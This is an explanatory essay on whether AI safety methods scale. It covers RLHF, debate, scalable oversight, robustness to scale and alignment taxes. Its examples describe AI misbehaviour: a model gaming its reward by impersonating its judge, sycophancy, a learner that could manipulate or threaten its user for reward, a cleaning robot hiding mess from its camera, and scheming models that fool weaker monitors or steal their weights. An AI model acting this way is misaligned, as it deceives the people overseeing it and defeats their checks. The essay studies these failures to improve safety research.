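# What it means for an AI safety method to scale: whether it would work on more capable systems and whether it shapes how they are built

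## What people mean when they say a safety method scales

An AI safety method is a technique, test or design rule meant to keep an AI system from doing harm that its developers do not intend. Some methods change how a model learns, while others are used to monitor its behavior or to help a company decide whether to release it. When researchers compare methods, they often ask whether a method "scales". Sometimes they mean whether it would still protect people once AI systems are far more capable than today's, and sometimes whether the companies building those systems would do anything differently because of it. Researchers can agree on the facts about a method and still disagree about whether it deserves more work, because they are asking different questions.

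### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the work of building such a model into sourcing data, pretraining, post-training and integrating it into a working system.

Pretraining usually takes the most computing power. In this stage, the model, a very large neural network, learns to predict what comes next in web-scale text and acquires most of its knowledge. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it needs post-training to answer questions and follow instructions reliably. Developers also increasingly look to post-training for gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

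The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers to a large set of prompts. Human ratings are slow and expensive, and training needs far more scores than people could supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The first model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the first model towards the kinds of answer that score well. In a common variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge rates the answers instead of people. With either method, if the scorer makes systematic errors, training can teach the model to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a chatbot that learns from users' approval may become sycophantic, agreeing with whatever they already believe.

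Developers can apply safety methods at any of these stages. Before pretraining, they can filter dangerous material out of the data. The Singapore document cites an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as post-training methods did. During post-training, RLHF and similar methods shape the model's behaviour. Arb Research, in its third annual review of technical AI safety, estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalent staff do this sort of work. Before release, red teams attack the model to find inputs that produce harmful behaviour, and evaluators measure dangerous capabilities against thresholds that can delay the launch. Once the model is in use, monitors screen its inputs and outputs. Design also matters, especially for AI agents, which take actions such as running code and can be confined to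 a sandbox that limits what they can access.

Interpretability, which tries to explain or predict a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it, can serve several of these purposes. For example, researchers might look for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to deception and check whether it appears during a test. Some developers already use interpretability techniques to supplement their evaluations, although the Singapore Consensus leaves open whether these techniques work better than simpler methods.

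Developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring, so that the failure of any one does less damage. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

### Three senses of "scales"

Alignment researchers most often say a method scales if it keeps working as AI becomes more capable, which is roughly how Paul Christiano defined the word in *Scalable AI control*. In RLHF, for example, a rater can tell whether a short summary is good but may have no idea whether a long proof is valid or a large program is free of hidden flaws. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that once AI systems match or exceed people across many tasks, people may struggle to judge what the systems do, which would make human feedback hard to use.

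Scalable oversight refers to methods, often AI-assisted, that help people judge work they could not judge alone. OpenAI already uses a modest version routinely. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that an AI model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews are positive.

Debate is a more ambitious version. In the form Buhl and colleagues describe, two AI systems in training argue over the answer to a question, a human judges the argument, and the verdict determines each system's reward. The hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy, because an equally capable opponent gains by exposing false claims, and the judge can often follow a criticism they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

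"Scale" can also mean that a method improves as developers use more computing power for it. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk given on behalf of a colleague, McAleer, Brown (2025) presented the view that aligning superintelligent AI requires such methods, because deceptive behaviour becomes more worrying as developers put more computing power into reinforcement learning.

More computing can make things worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge and no correct answers available during training. Under ordinary RLAIF, the rewards kept climbing while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did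 by 60%. The team then tried debate, in which the same model also plays a critic that earns whatever reward the solver loses. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic, and held up as training went on. A comparison run with access to the correct answers reached 77.3%. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, adding a rebuttal from the solver, which takes more computing, made up for much of the loss.

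That is encouraging for debate, but it does not show whether debate would work on more capable systems. Extra computing might steadily improve a safety method while the systems it oversees improve faster.

In the remaining sense, which is closer to business usage, a method scales if it spreads, above all to the few companies building the leading systems. The obstacle to this need not be scientific. The Singapore Consensus describes the science on AI-generated sexual abuse images of children as comparatively mature, and identifies the bottleneck as standardisation, adoption and how easily people can remove safeguards.

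### Applicable and influential

Two of these senses need their own names. A method is *applicable* at a given level of capability if, without new discoveries, developers can use it on systems at that level and it still provides the intended protection. A method is *influential* if it changes how developers build, train, test or run the most capable systems.

A method can be applicable to today's models but not to superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms human experts across most kinds of intellectual work, so any claim that a method is applicable should specify a level of capability. A method still counts as applicable if fitting it to a new model takes routine engineering, but not if it depends on somebody having a further insight later. A method has influence only if it changes what developers do, as when a test delays a release. A paper that everyone at a company has read but nobody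 has acted on has no influence in this sense.

Other writers draw this distinction in other terms. Christiano's *Desiderata for AI alignment* lists "competitive" and "scalable" as separate requirements. A competitive method yields systems about as efficient and capable as the best that developers could build without it. This affects a method's influence because a company with rivals will be reluctant to use one that makes its systems much worse, though other factors also affect adoption. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that technical researchers cannot ignore where their ideas end up and how others apply them. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* includes legibility to AI companies among its criteria for choosing a research problem. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the word "influential" for safety methods that researchers create early, but has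 no matching term for whether those methods keep working.

Whether a safety method works and whether it shapes how AI systems are built are separate questions, as current systems already show. The Singapore Consensus describes recent incidents that established methods, such as red-teaming and monitoring, could probably have prevented, but some developers had failed to apply them properly. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, is standard practice, yet many attacks still succeed. One competition produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems.

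The table sorts four methods by whether they would apply to systems whose work people can no longer judge without help. The placements are judgments, and some are uncertain.

| | Influential now | Not influential now |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausibly applicable beyond human judgment** | Written specifications of how a model should behave | Debate between AI systems |
| **Doubtful or inapplicable beyond human judgment** | RLHF | Formal verification of a frontier model's behaviour |

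Written specifications, which some companies call constitutions, set out in ordinary language what a model should and should not do. Publishing them is an emerging best practice among developers, and Arb Research notes that they become more useful as models get better at following instructions. Their placement in the table is probably the weakest, because a specification protects people only if training makes the model follow it and someone can check that it does. Checking may require methods that don't exist yet.

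RLHF is easier to place. Developers rely on it heavily, and its basic ingredient is a human opinion about whether an answer is good.

Debate is in the applicable row because its inventors designed it for that range, which is weaker than evidence that it works there. Kenton and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong, and they call the result an "encouraging early step". They had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer because, in preliminary runs without a limit, it won almost every exchange by being long-winded. Debate also took more training steps than ordinary RLAIF to reach its best accuracy and made the software more complicated, which gives a busy company a reason not to adopt it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites measurements from four oversight games in which debate did best, but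 every protocol's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* still listed exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property. Engineers can do this for some software, and it may eventually help with AI-written code or with the containment around a model. The Singapore document rules out strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier models themselves with current models and methods, so the technique fails for them even at today's level of capability.

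### A worked example

A simple way to combine the two properties is to multiply probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A would work on much more capable systems with probability 0.9, but developers will use it with probability only 0.05. Method B would work with probability 0.3, and developers will use it with probability 0.9. The chance that a method both works and is in use is then

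A: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

B: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

B scores six times as high as A, although A is much better science. More technical work on A would hardly help, since even a version certain to work would score only 0.05. To match B, A would need a 0.3 chance of being used.

The multiplication is only valid if the two probabilities are independent, and they rarely will be. Developers are more likely to adopt a method they have seen succeed. They may also adopt one because it is cheap, and it may be cheap because it does very little. We should therefore multiply the chance that developers use a method by the chance that it works *in the cases where they use it*. This correction cannot change the ranking here, because A's combined chance is between 0 and 0.05 and B's is between 0.2 and 0.3, however the two probabilities are linked. If the numbers were closer, the ranking could change.

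The calculation also treats B's 0.3 chance of working as fixed, but use can reveal failures that developers then repair. Sycophancy became a recognised safety problem partly through incidents among real users, some of them fatal, and the Singapore Consensus credits the analysis of incidents with improving how developers write specifications. If such experience raised B's chance of working from 0.3 to 0.5, its product would rise to 0.45, while A, being unused, would not improve in this way. But use reveals only the failures that happen at the current level of capability. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that techniques that work on present-day AI but fail on more powerful systems could create a false sense of security.

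The value of working on a method also depends on what would have happened without that work. Commercial teams have their own reasons to develop a method that makes a product better as well as safer, so a safety researcher who works on it may add very little. Suppose developers would have adopted B with probability 0.85 without any work by safety researchers, and would never have adopted A. The researcher's work on B then adds 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. Work on A adds the full 0.045, three times as much.

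## The view that a method must keep working as AI becomes more capable

Method A in that example would probably work on much more capable systems, but almost no developer would use it. Some researchers think methods like this are the most worth looking for. Their main reason is that if a safety method stops working at some level of capability, developers need a replacement before they reach that level, and nobody can guarantee that one will exist by then.

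### Christiano's definition

An early statement of this view is Paul Christiano's essay *Scalable AI control*, from *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Christiano used "AI control" to mean getting AI systems to do what we want, to the best of their abilities, which most researchers would now call alignment. The term now usually means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is trying to.

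Christiano wanted to minimise the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can pursue other values. Suppose developers could build a system that was superb at raising a company's share price, but their best system for improving customers' lives was mediocre. This would be a gap even if neither system disobeyed anyone. He thought such a gap might open because developers may become especially good at building systems that pursue simple, explicit objectives or rewards. If human values don't fit that form, the best systems may optimise a rough substitute for them.

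No such gap was apparent when Christiano wrote, so it was unclear what researchers could usefully experiment on. He proposed that they look for practical methods that would keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems improved, rather than ones that would eventually break down or need continuous innovation to keep pace. Researchers could then try a method on the weak systems they had and ask how well it would work on strong ones.

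Christiano qualified this definition by noting that capability does not rise along a single line, so we can only ask whether a method scales to a particular kind of progress. He started with simple, foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers, better optimisation strategies and richer classes of model. Researchers could later consider techniques that are impractical today, or try to design methods that would keep working after developments nobody had anticipated.

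One way to apply this view is to imagine a reinforcement learning system, which learns to earn as much reward as it can, improving until it always picks the output that earns the highest reward. If a safety method fails in that case, it was relying on the system's limitations. Christiano credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, with this style of thinking.

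The thought experiment assumes that reinforcement learning will remain dominant, which Christiano considered plausible but unlikely. This assumption has proved more accurate than Christiano expected, since reinforcement learning is now a routine stage in building a frontier model. The thought experiment also assumes that nobody will get better at designing rewards, which Christiano considered implausible but assumed in order to isolate a research problem.

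A method can also pass the test if it needs some further work, since very few algorithms carry over unchanged to a radically different setting. Christiano would be happy with a method that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or that took a constant amount of work to apply to each new problem. A method fails if it depends on insights nobody has had yet, or on an amount of extra work that is unknown or large relative to all AI research.

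Suppose, for illustration, that two methods each take ten researcher-years to adapt to one generation of models. If the first method also takes ten for every later generation, ten generations take 100 in total. If the work for the second doubles each time, the tenth generation alone takes 5,120. Both methods might look equally good to a company that tried them only on the first generation.

### Two methods that stop working

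Christiano gives two examples of methods that don't scale. In one, a user asks a reinforcement learner for something and, if it succeeds, presses a button that controls its reward. Christiano thought this would be a fine approach for the systems of the time, although they weren't clever enough to make it worth doing.

The problem arises when the learner becomes better than the user at the task. Christiano's example is a world-class party planner. The user rewards plans that look good, so the learner produces those, and they may not lead to good parties. The learner is also rewarded whenever the button is pressed, whatever the reason. Once it is capable of manipulating, deceiving or threatening the user, doing so may earn it more reward than planning parties. Yet the learner could use its full skill to secure its own future rewards. If its income depended on parties, it would throw the most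 profitable ones it could.

RLHF is a more elaborate version of the button, with a reward model doing most of the pressing. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* reaches the same conclusion about RLHF, that it works pretty well for current models but probably won't scale to superhuman ones. The Google model that learned to impersonate its judge had found a way to press its own button. The experiment shows that this can happen, but because the judge was a weaker AI model, it doesn't show how capable a system would have to be to fool careful people.

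That model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell, which suggests perhaps the strongest argument for this view. A company that plans to replace a safety method when it stops working needs to notice when that happens. If the failure is that the model's output looks better than it is, the company's usual measurements may improve as the method fails.

Christiano's other example is a self-driving car that imitates people. Developers record an expert driver's actions along with the car's sensor readings, train a model to predict what the expert would do, and use its predictions to control the car. Even if this produces acceptable driving, the model also learns the expert's delay in reacting. A human driver takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, even when expecting them. At 30 metres per second, a car travels nine metres during a 0.3-second delay. A better learning algorithm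 would not help, because it would copy the delay more faithfully.

Developers could get better driving by specifying the goal (no crashes, a smooth ride, a quick arrival) and letting the system work out how to achieve it. But they would then have to specify the goal correctly, which is the step that failed with the reward button.

The reward button fails on safety because a capable enough learner may turn against the user's interests. The imitating car does nothing its makers would object to, but its performance falls further and further behind what a computer could do. In the terms defined earlier, imitation might remain applicable indefinitely while losing its competitiveness.

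Christiano counts both as failures, and the 2017 slides, also titled *Scalable AI control*, explain why. The goal in the slides is to build an "aligned analog" of a "benchmark" AI, meaning whatever kind of system actually works. The analog must be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and must remain so as the ingredients of AI improve. If researchers can't produce one, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI grows in influence. Society then faces a legal and political problem, which is harder the further the researchers were from succeeding. Christiano's test is mainly about whether a method works, but by requiring efficiency it also covers one of the main reasons a company might refuse to use it.

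### A method designed to scale

Christiano's slides also sketch a method that might keep working as AI becomes more capable. The key challenge in reinforcement learning is to produce a reward that reflects what people want, even when the learner knows more than they do. Christiano proposes improving the judge along with the learner.

A human expert first trains a weak agent, for example by giving it feedback or demonstrations to imitate. The expert and the agent then work together and think for longer, which should lead to better decisions than either would reach quickly alone. They use this improved judgment to train a stronger agent, which joins the expert for the next round, and so on. In the party example, the user would assess the new planner's proposals with help from the previous planner, which is almost as good and which the user already has reason to trust.

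According to the slides, the method works only if, at every round, the human and the agent, given extra time, together outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned. The expert must also be able to train a weaker agent, and learning must be robust. Even if these conditions were met, the method would cover only model-free reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from rewards without building a model of its environment.

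This was a research programme, and the slides contain no evidence that it works. But it shows what it would mean for a method not to rely on the learner being weak. The judge is supposed to improve whenever the learner does, whereas an ordinary human rater is equally good in every round.

### Why plan for the worse cases

In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano guessed that doing nothing would "scale" to the AI progress that actually occurs, an admission that seems to undercut the rest of the piece. The guess restated Christiano's then-optimistic view that by the time people are good at building AI systems that do anything at all, they will be good at building systems that do what people want. If so, no further insight is necessary, and doing nothing counts as a method that scales.

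Christiano compares this work to designing safety features at a car company. Even if next year's model will obviously include all reasonable precautions, somebody still has to think of them, and imagining cars without them is a good way to do that. Likewise, Christiano imagines unfavourable kinds of progress partly to hedge against them and partly to find useful research problems. Both reasons apply even if the bad outcomes are unlikely.

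I think this defence succeeds, but it makes whether a method scales depend on which imagined futures we test it against. Two researchers can then disagree about a method just because one imagines worse futures than the other.

A more recent argument for doing nothing is that safety is itself a capability, so it should improve along with the others as developers scale up their models. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) agrees that safety is a capability but argues that it will not be solved on its own. The essay also argues that if more powerful systems turn out to resemble scaled-up versions of current ones, developers can learn about them from current models, and a method that shows no sign of working today is unlikely to work later.

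Christiano would probably agree with much of that, since he asked for methods that are practical as well as scalable. But some difficulties arise only once AI systems outperform their human overseers. He considers two ways to study these difficulties early. Researchers can pick narrow domains where AI already outperforms people and people find the results hard to judge. Or they can build an analogy in which a simple learner that has trouble communicating its goals has to direct a much more powerful AI assistant.

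The analogy could make the problem look easier or harder than it is. The simple learner might pass its reward signal to the assistant, which a human can't do, so a solution could work in the experiment but be useless in reality. The experiment could also include difficulties that real life doesn't, such as building a realistic stand-in for a person. And some dangers may depend on the assistant's absolute capability rather than its advantage over the learner.

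### Scaling up, scaling down and relative scale

Christiano's test is about what happens as systems improve. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) widened the question to three kinds of change in capability and argued that an AI design should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, under each.

*Robustness to scaling up* means that a design does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess and then stop it from switching off its camera, so that cleaning is the easiest way left to earn the reward. A more capable robot might stack boxes in front of the mess. Garrabrant suggests checking a design by imagining that the AI's objective were actually maximised. This design fails the check because a house with no *visible* mess could still be filthy. It would fail even if every robot built so far had cleaned diligently.

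*Robustness to scaling down* means that a design does not depend on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts on its predictions. If its predictions were perfect, it would take only actions that those people approved of. But small errors could multiply, especially if the system stacks many predictions, with one imagined person consulting another, and the system might end up pursuing a more or less random goal. If each step in such a chain is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is free of error only about 37% of the time.

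*Robustness to relative scale* means that a design does not depend on its parts being about equally capable. If one part of a system suggests plans and another checks them for problems, making the first much stronger may lead it to find plans that exploit the second's weaknesses. The same concern appears in the talk Brown gave on McAleer's behalf, which described simpler models as inadequate monitors because an advanced model could selectively appear aligned.

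Garrabrant was very worried by proposals that did not seem strongly robust to scale, partly because of a belief that AI was at an early point on a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. If so, AI could quickly become much more capable, and people would have to live with the scaled-up systems. But Garrabrant also thought robustness was very hard to achieve, so people might have to depend on systems without it. In that case, Garrabrant thought, they should know they are doing so and be careful not to push those systems too far.

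### Replies to Garrabrant

Several alignment researchers wrote in the comments that they used the vocabulary regularly. Others questioned how much each kind of robustness matters.

One commenter cared less about scaling down than scaling up, because developers can test whether a component is comfortably above the level at which the whole system would fail. That seems right when the required level is known, but it is less reassuring if the component must be perfect, as may be the case for long chains of predictions.

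The same commenter thought relative scale might be manageable, since developers can often measure how capable the parts are. Some schemes need only assume that a model doesn't improve much in a single step of training. Adam Shimi, commenting on Garrabrant's essay, saw no general reason to expect the parts to differ greatly in power, especially when developers train them in the same way.

The counterargument is that the game may be asymmetric, with skill at one role growing faster than skill at the other. Kenton and colleagues' long-winded critic is an example, since the contest was unfair even though the same model played both solver and critic.

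Another commenter, drawing on the study of complex systems, argued more generally that properties that look independent of scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude. For example, an animal ten times as tall with the same proportions would weigh about 1,000 times as much, but its bones would have only 100 times the cross-sectional area to support that weight. A skeleton with a dog's proportions would fail well before it reached the size of an elephant, which is why elephants have such thick leg bones.

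This is probably the most important of the replies. It suggests that no amount of success over a small range of capability can establish that a method works at every level. Anyone who claims a method is robust to scale should therefore specify the range, much as Christiano asked people to specify the kind of progress. The reply also makes it seem unrealistic to demand unlimited robustness, but that doesn't help if the method fails at a level developers will soon reach.

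One suggestion for methods that are not robust was to work out exactly how they fail. For example, an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, may be safe at any level of capability as long as its containment holds. Developers who know this can concentrate on the containment. Someone else worried that inventors would scrap promising but flawed ideas if they learned the ideas don't scale, when they could publish them with their failures and let others repair them.

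### When an approach only works if it is perfect

Shimi later came to think that scaling down was more important than it had seemed. The idea had looked like a criticism of solutions that work in the limit, and nobody had anything close to such a solution. Shimi's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), published by the AI company Conjecture, argues that the idea applies much more widely and is useful whenever someone claims that solving some other problem would be enough to solve alignment.

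Interpretability is Shimi's main example. If researchers could understand everything a model was thinking, they could catch every dangerous plan, perhaps with an automatic supervisor running constantly. Critics usually reply that this is impossible or will take too long. Shimi grants for the sake of argument that it might be possible, but points out that if the tools are great and still miss something relevant to safety, the argument that interpretability is *enough* fails. Shimi concludes that researchers should work on other things as well, not that interpretability is worthless.

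Shimi treats another claim the same way. Some researchers argue that if we can align one AI with one person, that AI can help us solve the harder problem of many AIs serving many people. But the argument works only if the AI has learned what its user would want on full reflection and pursues it. Shimi thinks we are likely to have a much more modest AI long before that, such as one that does what its user asks without killing anyone, and that we may need to manage many AIs and many people with only that.

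A commenter objected that Garrabrant's version concerns an imperfect AI, whereas Shimi's concerns an imperfect *solution*, and that it is hard to see how any approach could work if it were flawed. Shimi accepted the difference but replied that an approach can fall short of its strongest version without being flawed. For example, interpretability tools that could detect only a few well-defined problems, such as deception, might be very useful if other researchers had characterised those problems mathematically. Another commenter added that the goal itself could be flawed, because "human values" may be a less coherent idea than the approach requires.

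Shimi's test complicates the case for methods that keep working at any level of capability. A researcher can make a method look excellent in the limit by assuming that every part of it works perfectly, but developers will only ever have an imperfect version. In an earlier comment on Garrabrant, Shimi suggested checking both whether a proposal breaks when everything is optimal and whether it works *only* when everything is optimal. Defence-in-depth does better on the second check because it combines several safeguards without relying on any one of them being complete.

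### Safety that improves with computing power

In a newer and more specific form of this view, Jesse Hoogland, executive director of the research organisation Timaeus, argues in *The Sweet Lesson* (2025) that solutions to AI safety should scale with computing power. He draws this as a corollary of Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods which exploit growing computing power have tended to beat those that build in human knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about which problems to choose, rather than what solutions should look like, and favours problems that scaling doesn't already solve.

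Christiano's worry about future work explains the attraction. A company may not get a new insight that it needs in time, but it can buy more computing, and it will be buying a great deal anyway.

Hoogland's examples include debate, which people can run for longer, and deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers and can use more computing for that reasoning. Another example is control in the modern sense, in which researchers play a red team against a blue team to estimate how likely a scheming model would be to succeed at, for instance, stealing its own weights. Playing for longer makes the estimate more reliable.

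Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is the clearest example of this idea. It would act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an action an AI agent is about to take will lead to catastrophe. It is meant to do this in a Bayesian way, by averaging the predictions of many theories that could explain the available evidence, with each theory weighted by its probability.

Suppose that one theory has a weight of 0.9 and implies a 0.001 chance of disaster, while a less likely theory has a weight of 0.1 and implies a 0.2 chance. The average is

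0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

or about 2%. If the guardrail stopped after finding only the more likely theory, it would report 0.1%, roughly a twentieth of the right figure. More computing lets it find more theories. In a passage that Hoogland quotes, Bengio and colleagues write that "more computation means better and more trustworthy answers". Real problems have far too many theories to list, so the proposal relies on GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to sample theories roughly in proportion to their weights. Bengio also expects the cost to be competitive with that of running the agent under supervision.

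It is less clear whether the guardrail would reach good answers soon enough. When a program estimates something by averaging independent random samples, its error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so making the estimate ten times as precise takes 100 times as much computing. Hoogland lists as open questions whether the GFlowNet procedure provably converges and how the quality of its approximation improves.

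The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has a similar plan for interpretability. In Matolcsi's description, which Hoogland quotes, an algorithm uses a computing budget to build up an explanation of a model's behaviour piece by piece. Researchers score the explanation by how well it covers what is important to explain. A small budget should therefore yield the explanations most relevant to safety, and a larger one should fill in the rest.

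This would partly answer Shimi's objection, because an incomplete explanation could still cover the worst dangers. But the algorithm would have to find those dangers early, and Hoogland asks whether the natural biases of learning algorithms might prevent that.

### What theory can say about the limit

Putting more resources into any of these procedures helps only if it leads to a safe result. Hoogland therefore asks theorists to work out what each procedure would converge to given enough computing and data, perhaps under some simplifying assumptions. Experimenters then check whether those assumptions are reasonable and whether training has converged. This division of labour comes from a talk by Irving on scalable oversight.

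In debate, for example, one known problem is the obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a mistake that even an honest and capable opponent can't locate. Theorists have proposed a variant called prover-estimator debate to avoid this problem. Even if they can prove that honesty wins in the variant's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, experimenters still have to find out whether training reaches that equilibrium.

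Theorists used to begin by listing the properties an ideal predictor or agent should have, then ask what sort of system would satisfy them. One result is logical induction, which describes how an ideal reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Hoogland thinks researchers now know roughly what kinds of systems advanced AI might consist of, so they can study the limits of the training procedures developers use. Hoogland recommends both approaches, because continued scaling could bring developers close to those limits suddenly. Critics doubt that reasoning about unlimited resources is a good guide to the systems people will build.

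One commenter on *The Sweet Lesson* asked what was new, since researchers already called this *scalable* alignment. The reply was that "scalable oversight" means extending human-level oversight to systems beyond human level. Methods for doing this often improve with computing power, but researchers had left that as an unstated hope rather than a requirement.

RLHF shows why the distinction matters. Another commenter pointed out that it also improves with computing power, because a larger reward model's scores diverge less from the true reward as training continues. RLHF therefore seems to partly satisfy Hoogland's requirement. But a larger reward model only predicts the raters' opinions more accurately, which doesn't help with work that the raters can't judge.

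## The view that a method must be one that AI developers will use

Even if debate or Bengio's guardrail worked at any level of capability, it would protect people only from the systems that developers built or ran with it. Some researchers therefore start by asking whether a company under commercial pressure would use a method. They usually discuss this as the method's *competitiveness*, which Christiano also asked for. A method's *safety tax*, or *alignment tax*, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance it imposes.

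### The argument from competition

Suppose several companies are building frontier models, and each gains customers and influence by having a better or cheaper one. If one company adopts a safety method that makes its models noticeably worse or more expensive, it may later drop the method to keep up. Or it may keep the method and fall behind, so that the most capable systems come from companies that never used it. In both cases, the systems most able to do harm lack the protection, however good the method is.

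Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that developers have strong incentives to make their best systems more capable, so safety strategies that can't scale accordingly "(and competitively)" risk becoming obsolete. The argument is about strategies that keep a system safe by limiting what it can do, for example by building narrow specialists instead of general-purpose agents. But Carlsmith also wants methods based on human feedback to "scale competitively", which means that they must keep working as systems become more capable, without making their users fall behind competitors.

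Carlsmith describes how the pressure could build. A company that spends time on safety has less time to make its systems more capable. If one company cuts back on safety to gain a lead, its rivals have a reason to do the same, which gives the first company a reason to cut back further. If the careful companies refuse to cut back, the least careful companies may end up with the most powerful systems.

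*Safety and performance with competing managers*, an essay on a simple mathematical model, shows how this can happen even when everyone would prefer to be safe. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, each developer's chance of winning a contest equals its share of the total performance, but if anyone causes a disaster, every developer pays a fixed cost instead. Take two developers and some invented numbers. A careful developer avoids disaster with probability 0.9. A hasty one avoids it with probability 0.8 but performs twice as well. Winning is worth 1, and a disaster costs each developer 0.5. If both are careful, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and each can expect

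0.81 × 1/2 − 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.31

If one of them becomes hasty, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 0.72, but the hasty developer now has two thirds of the total performance and can expect

0.72 × 2/3 − 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.34

The careful rival can expect only 0.10, but would get 0.14 by becoming hasty too. So both end up hasty with 0.14 each, less than half what each would have had if both had stayed careful.

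The strength of this pressure depends on how much a small lead is worth. *Information Hazards in AI Races* analyses a similar model and finds that, under most assumptions, races are at least as dangerous, and sometimes more so, when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. Learning how capable their rivals are can make developers safer if they find that they are far apart and so compete less, but it can also increase the risk.

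These models rest on the assumption that safety reduces performance. They can't be used to estimate the size of the reduction, which varies a great deal from method to method.

### What a method can cost

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and split it in two. A proposal has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system would do the things people want advanced AI for.

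A proposal can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In imitative amplification, for example, a model learns to imitate the answers that a person gives with its help, and the two improve together in rounds, as in Christiano's scheme. Hubinger thought this would probably be efficient enough to train for tasks that are mostly thinking, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. The finished system should perform well enough if people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. If some problems need an insight that no team of people working in this way can reproduce, the system will fail at them however efficient its training was.

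Safety checks can also make training uncompetitive. Hubinger's version of imitative amplification includes regular inspections for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. If the training process rarely produces models transparent enough to pass, developers may wait a long time for one.

Hubinger also rejects the easiest option, which is to do nothing. A team that builds no advanced AI can't directly cause a catastrophe with it, but the team also doesn't change what everyone else does. A proposal must therefore be both safe and competitive.

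Later work kept Hubinger's division with small changes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls the first part *implementation competitiveness* and describes the whole requirement as not imposing too much of an alignment tax. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), which slightly predates Hubinger's division, separates performance, cost and date. Including date is useful because a system can be as good and as cheap as its rivals and still arrive too late.

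Jan Leike, who was then leading safety work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A *development tax* is the money and effort spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

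Leike suggests expressing the performance tax as the extra computing needed to win back the lost performance. If a model must always write two answers and keep the better one, its tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

times as much computing, a tax of 30%. (Leike's essay gives 40%, which counts the answer that the model would have written anyway.)

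Leike based rough figures for the other two taxes on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it should shrink as a share of the total when models become more expensive. The process took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three for later models, once the team could reuse its code and data. Leike warned against extrapolating from this, because the same techniques will stop working at some level of capability and their replacements will need new infrastructure.

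The performance tax on InstructGPT was negative for most uses. Human raters preferred a small version of it to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, because the original hadn't been trained to help them. This complicates the idea of a tax, since the same training made the model both safer and easier to sell.

Some safeguards do make products worse. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses, and its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer restrictions, became more widely used. Leike acknowledges that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

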